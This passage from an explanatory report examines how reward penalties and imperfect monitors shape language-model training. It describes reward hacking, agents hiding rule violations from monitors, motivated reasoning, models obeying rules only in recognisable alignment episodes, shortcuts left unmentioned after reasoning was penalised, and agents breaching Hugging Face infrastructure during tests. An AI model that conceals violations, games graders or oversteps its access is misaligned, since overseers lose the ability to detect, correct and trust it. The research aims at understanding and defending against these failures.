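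In the counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% when there were no penalties. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty on filler openings took effect. The most common habits persisted at low rates. By the end, an average reply still triggered nearly two of the 20 penalties found in that task, compared with more than four without Dynalize.

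Some habits seemed to return in a new form. The software accepted a penalty on overlong stories at step 25, later dropped it, and accepted it again at step 45, when stories were running past their natural ending into repeated epilogues. At step 50 it added a separate penalty for sentimental epilogues. These may have replaced the earlier habit, or they may have been there all along and gone unnoticed.

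A different repair gives clearer evidence that new habits replace old ones. Baldo and colleagues retrained the counselling reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs, each favouring a reply without the known habits. When they used it for training, the benchmark score still rose and then fell. They describe the new habits as mostly different, and one, giving curt replies such as "Night.", was the reverse of the old padding. However, at least six of the 15 new habits closely resemble earlier ones, including stacking questions and repeating the person's words back to them.

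### When penalties add up

A response can trigger several penalties at once, and together they may outweigh the reward for writing well. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, describe this happening to a small model (500 million parameters) that they trained to write social media posts about news articles. They rewarded posts for resembling past posts that had done well, typically with 0.1 to 0.8 points.

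In the first run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight of its posts for an article were identical, often just the headline and a link. Krishnan and Evans then penalised similar posts. The model began repeating phrases within each post, so they penalised repetition too. When they added penalties for copying the prompt, suspicious patterns and empty posts, the model began to echo its prompt, then its system prompt, and then any familiar text.

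They concluded that the model was avoiding penalties instead of seeking rewards, and cut the penalties by 60–75%. The paper gives 0.85 points as both the total penalty that caused the failure and the maximum after the repair. The total that caused the failure was probably 2.8, which the paper gives as an earlier maximum, because going from 2.8 to 0.85 is a 70% cut, within the reported range.

An invented example shows why the total penalty matters. Suppose an original post earns 0.60 points, a copied headline that escapes every check earns 0.35, and 10% of original posts trigger all the penalties by mistake. The original post earns 0.25 points more before penalties, so it scores higher on average only if the total penalty is below 0.25/0.10, or 2.5 points. A total of 2.8 favours copying, and a total of 0.85 favours original posts. If half of original posts triggered the penalties, the limit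 would fall to 0.5, and even the reduced total of 0.85 would favour copying.

Krishnan and Evans recommend keeping the maximum total penalty below 50% of typical positive rewards. This is a rule of thumb at best, because they didn't test other limits, and their own total after the repair, 0.85, is larger than any typical reward. Their training method also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a penalty's size, as it does in GRPO.

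The counselling run with Dynalize also broke the rule, yet its benchmark score held up. Each penalty was 0.5, more than half the average score of 0.92, and most replies triggered at least one. For that kind of reward model, only the differences between scores matter, so "50% of typical rewards" has no fixed meaning. Adding 10 points to every score would raise the supposed limit by 5 without changing training.

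## Penalties that depend on an imperfect monitor

The same arithmetic applies to misconduct more serious than copying a headline to escape a set of penalties. Developers train agents on long tasks with rules, such as a ban on looking at the answer key. A monitor, often another language model, checks the agent's work and deducts points for each violation it finds. If the monitor misses a violation, the agent earns the same reward as if it had succeeded honestly.

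*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that when the monitor is imperfect, a penalty for stealing looks exactly like a penalty for getting caught stealing. An agent can avoid the penalty by obeying the rule or by becoming harder to catch, and training reinforces whichever earns more reward.

### The incentive to hide

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that gain reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. In the invented example below, an agent gains 1 point for success and loses P points for each detection, whether or not it succeeds.

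| Behaviour | Chance of success | Chance of detection | Average reward, P = 0 | P = 1 | P = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Violates them openly | 90% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.10 | −3.90 |
| Violates them and hides it | 80% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A penalty of 1 makes open violations unprofitable, but a hidden violation still earns more than twice as much as honest work. Honest work earns the most only if the penalty is above 5. If more training cut the chance of detecting a hidden violation from 10% to 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 50. This is why Baum argues that more training can make an agent less safe.

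False alarms again limit how large the penalty can be. If the monitor also flagged 2% of honest work, any penalty above 15 would make an honest attempt worth less than doing nothing.

The monitor's statistics can look reassuring even when training has made violations more common. Suppose that before training, the agent openly breaks the rules in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor flags 80 of them. After training with P = 1, the agent breaks the rules in 500 of 1,000 attempts but hides it each time, so the monitor flags only 50.

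Baum then argues that training can affect how the agent interprets rules. A ban on opening the answer key is evidence that the developer wants the agent to solve the problem itself, so a cooperative agent would also avoid finding the answers elsewhere. If violations increase the agent's reward overall, training favours an agent that treats the ban as an obstacle and looks for a way round it.

A similar incentive affects the agent's written reasoning, even if nobody grades it. Standard training applies one advantage to the whole output, so reasoning that leads to a well-rewarded action becomes more likely along with the action. Suppose that, with P = 1, an agent sometimes begins by arguing that a rule doesn't apply, and then commits a hidden violation 90% of the time. At other times it begins by considering the rule's purpose, and then commits one 10% of the time. If it follows the rules the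 rest of the time, the average rewards are 0.66 and 0.34 respectively, so training makes the agent more likely to argue that the rule doesn't apply. This is motivated reasoning, in which the agent argues for a conclusion it already had an incentive to reach.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) used a language model to rate other models' reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). On every task, reasoning became more motivated as reinforcement learning progressed, and models used it to justify acting against the written principles they were supposed to follow. The rating model had access to those principles, so its ratings may partly reflect the violations themselves.

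### Whether models pursue the reward

The table shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but a model might not learn that behaviour. Training can reinforce a hidden violation only after one appears among the samples. If a model has only broken the rules openly, a penalty of 1 leaves honest work as the best option it has tried, so a penalty applied early enough may teach it to work honestly.

The incentive also doesn't require a model to think about its reward, because training can strengthen a rewarded habit even in a model with no concept of a grader. But a model that does consider what the grader wants could apply that reasoning to new situations, including ones where it concludes that nobody is checking.

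In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI, tested a model for reward-seeking. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents about two equivalent ways of writing a loop in code. One copy read that graders reward the first way and OpenAI's leadership prefers the second, and the other read the reverse. If each copy then writes loops the way it read that graders reward, the model is reward-seeking.

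The researchers applied this test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning progressed, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less. Training also affected honesty. In a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise, a late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than an early version's did.

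Results for other models are mixed. *Why do models task game* reports that beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability influence whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce Højmark and colleagues' result with Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't make every model a reward-seeker, and the difference may be due to the tasks, the amount of training or the model.

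A model that often cheats may not be pursuing reward itself. A contributor to the forum discussion *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suspects that o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, and that it would not seize control of its reward if it could. The contributor still expects a stronger version of this tendency to make reinforcement learning unsafe.

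### Telling training contexts apart

Developers also train models directly on good conduct. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), describes this alignment training as separate from agentic training, in which models learn to complete tasks with tools. Baum objects that an agent that can tell the two apart can learn to respect the rules only when it is in alignment training.

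To extend the example, suppose 10% of training episodes are for alignment and have a perfect monitor, and the rest are ordinary tasks with the monitor from the table. The penalty is 3.

| Policy | Alignment episodes | Ordinary tasks | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rules | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always commit hidden violations | −2.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Follow the rules only in alignment episodes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

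If the agent can't tell the episodes apart, it does best to follow the rules in all of them. If it can, it earns the most by following the rules only in the alignment episodes, and anyone looking at just those episodes would see what appeared to be perfectly successful training.

Models sometimes notice a grader during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. This doesn't establish that the model can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks, because the awareness could be equally common in both.

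Shared parameters also make it harder for a model to behave differently in alignment training and ordinary tasks. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' experiments on system prompts, cheating that a model learned with one prompt was just as common with a prompt that forbade it. Good conduct could spread from alignment training to ordinary tasks in the same way. Conditional obedience remains a risk, which developers can reduce by placing thorough checks at random among ordinary tasks so that the agent can't predict them.

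### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Monitors often read a model's written reasoning because it can reveal intentions that the final answer doesn't. In March 2025, OpenAI's study *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught cheating on programming tasks much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. It also warned that penalising the reasoning could teach models to hide their intentions while still cheating.

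Google later found a similar effect by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

- The frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%.
- Features of solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
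- At the start, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them. By the end, this share was 36.4%.

A developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty had removed most of the problem. As a rough guide, suppose shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in suspicious words would then come from the model saying less about its shortcuts or describing them in other terms.

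In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because reinforcement learning can make shortcuts more common without a penalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

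### Whether a suppressed behaviour stays suppressed

A penalty can stop a behaviour and still leave it easy to restore. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to misbehave, trained them to stop, and then trained them further to see whether the behaviour returned.

In one experiment, models learned to follow planted hints that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. The exploit rate is the share of questions for which a model gives the correct answer without the hint but the planted wrong answer with it. This measure doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, so a model can't lower its exploit rate just by not mentioning the hint.

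Earlier research had found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a response. A model may then refuse to start misbehaving but carry on if something gets it started. He and colleagues' method, PEARL, therefore also trains the model to recover partway through:

1. Collect bad responses from the misbehaving model.
2. Cut them off at random points.
3. Have the model continue from these points as well as from ordinary prompts.
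4. Score the continuations with GRPO, comparing each one only with others from the same starting point.

Updates apply only to the words the model adds, so it learns to abandon a bad response without learning to write the bad beginning. The last step also matters because the model behaves well on most ordinary prompts, and those easy cases could otherwise dominate training.

The table shows accuracy without hints and the exploit rate, both in percent. "Later" means after further training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints.

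| Training | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Exploit rate | Later | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Exploit rate | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5 | 26.1 | – | 53.8 | 19.8 | – |
| Taught to follow hints | 45.5 | 70.3 | – | 46.8 | 71.9 | – |
| Then gradient ascent | 57.5 | 46.1 | – | 38.9 | 0.3 | – |
| Then good examples | 58.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 46.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Then GRPO | 55.5 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 23.6 | 79.1 | 4.9 |
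| Then PEARL | 58.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 49.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

PEARL had the highest accuracy of the four repairs on both models. Gradient ascent gave Qwen the lowest exploit rate, but only because it made Qwen's responses incoherent. With a hint in the prompt, Qwen then answered 0.3% of questions correctly.

After PEARL, harmless training brought some of the behaviour back in both models, though on GPT-OSS less came back than after the other repairs. Only about 115 of the 200 test questions count towards GPT-OSS's exploit rate, so 1.7% is about two questions and 6.0% about seven. On Qwen, the rates after harmless training are almost the same for PEARL and for good examples.

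He and colleagues also retrained the repaired models on the original hint-following data. On GPT-OSS, the behaviour returned most slowly after PEARL, but on Qwen, training on good examples lasted better when there was more of this data. A low exploit rate right after training was therefore a poor predictor of how long the repair would last.

PEARL's advantage was clearer for misconduct with no obvious trigger. After GPT-OSS was trained on insecure computer code, 29.5% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, for example by giving advice that could hurt the user. Training on good examples cut this to 3.6%, GRPO to 0.75% and PEARL to almost zero. After 6,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 17.4% for the model repaired with good examples. After 18,000 more, it was 3.2% for the GRPO model and still near zero for the PEARL model.

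In these experiments, the researchers knew what the misbehaviour was and could recognise it, so they weren't testing concealment. The results still suggest that developers should repeat their tests after every later stage of training, even if it seems unrelated.

### The case for penalising what the monitor catches

It still makes sense to penalise misconduct that a monitor catches. In the first example, open violations would earn 0.90 without a penalty, more than any other behaviour, so training would reinforce them.

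Small violations can also lead to larger ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model on examples of cheating that did minor harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm from 28% to 78%. Those tasks were artificial and similar in structure. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, used reinforcement learning instead, and the cheating spread to coding environments built differently from those in training.

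Penalties can work even when checks are rare. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) apply the economics of law enforcement, in which a large fine can make up for infrequent inspection. They show that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the developer can make the penalty as large as necessary. If an agent can erase the evidence easily enough, no penalty deters every type. Stronger auditing also makes the agents that still break the rules hide more, so the share of violations caught can fall.

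GRPO can undermine the condition about large penalties because its scaling can cancel a penalty's size, as it did with the fine for wrong answers. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains seven honest failures and one hidden violation that succeeds. The violation's advantage is +2.65 if the monitor misses it and −2.65 if the monitor catches it, whether the penalty is 6 points or 600. If the monitor catches only 10% of violations, these groups on balance encourage the violation, however large the penalty is. A developer who relies on rare audits therefore needs a version of GRPO that preserves the penalty's size.

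Rewarding an agent for stopping can reduce the penalty needed to deter unwanted behaviour. Gans and Holden apply this idea to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' messages to each other mostly concerned tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Stopping earned nothing, and the agents expected that an unauthorised attempt would at worst lose them credit for the task, so making one could never leave them worse off than stopping.

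On an impossible task with the odds from the first table, a hidden violation earns less than stopping only if the penalty exceeds 8 points. If the agent gets 0.6 points for stopping and reporting that it is stuck, any penalty above 2 points is enough. But if the same credit applied to every task, the agent would also do better to give up whenever its chance of honest success was below 60%, which would bring back excessive abstention.

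Baum accepts that better monitors help but sees them as part of a contest that developers may need to win every time. That is a strong reason to look for training methods that don't reward undetected violations. Until developers have such a method, removing the penalties would leave the reward for cheating in place. Confessions are rewarded separately, so they can provide extra evidence without penalising the model for an honest report.

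### Evidence that conduct has changed

A fall in flags could mean that an agent has become more honest or that it hides more. To tell which, a developer needs a measure that training didn't use, and the most direct is to closely examine a random sample of attempts that the monitor passed. In the example with 1,000 attempts, an investigator who checked 50 unflagged ones would find about one violation before training and about 24 afterwards, although flags had fallen from 80 to 50. The check works only if the investigator can recognise violations that the monitor missed.

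Developers can also build tests in which cheating changes the result, as with the planted hints. Højmark and colleagues' method also tests the model's motive. If a model stays honest whether it believes the grader rewards honesty or success at any cost, its behaviour probably doesn't depend on being graded.

It would also be a good sign if a model became more open as it cheated less. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 model versions on tasks where the instructions conflicted with the tests. Versions that cheated less were more likely to report the conflict, with a correlation of −0.74. After correcting for errors in the keyword search, the researchers estimated that about 83% of reports from honest attempts mentioned the conflict, compared with 51% after cheating. Because this comparison is across different models, it can't show how a penalty changes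 any one of them. In Google's run, however, the model cheated more and became less open.

Signals inside the network may provide a check that doesn't rely on the model's words. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating and that probes (small detectors that read a model's internal activity) can find it. A developer could compare the probes' readings before and after applying a penalty. If the readings were also used to set the penalty, training would reward changing the signal as well, and the developer would need another independent measure.
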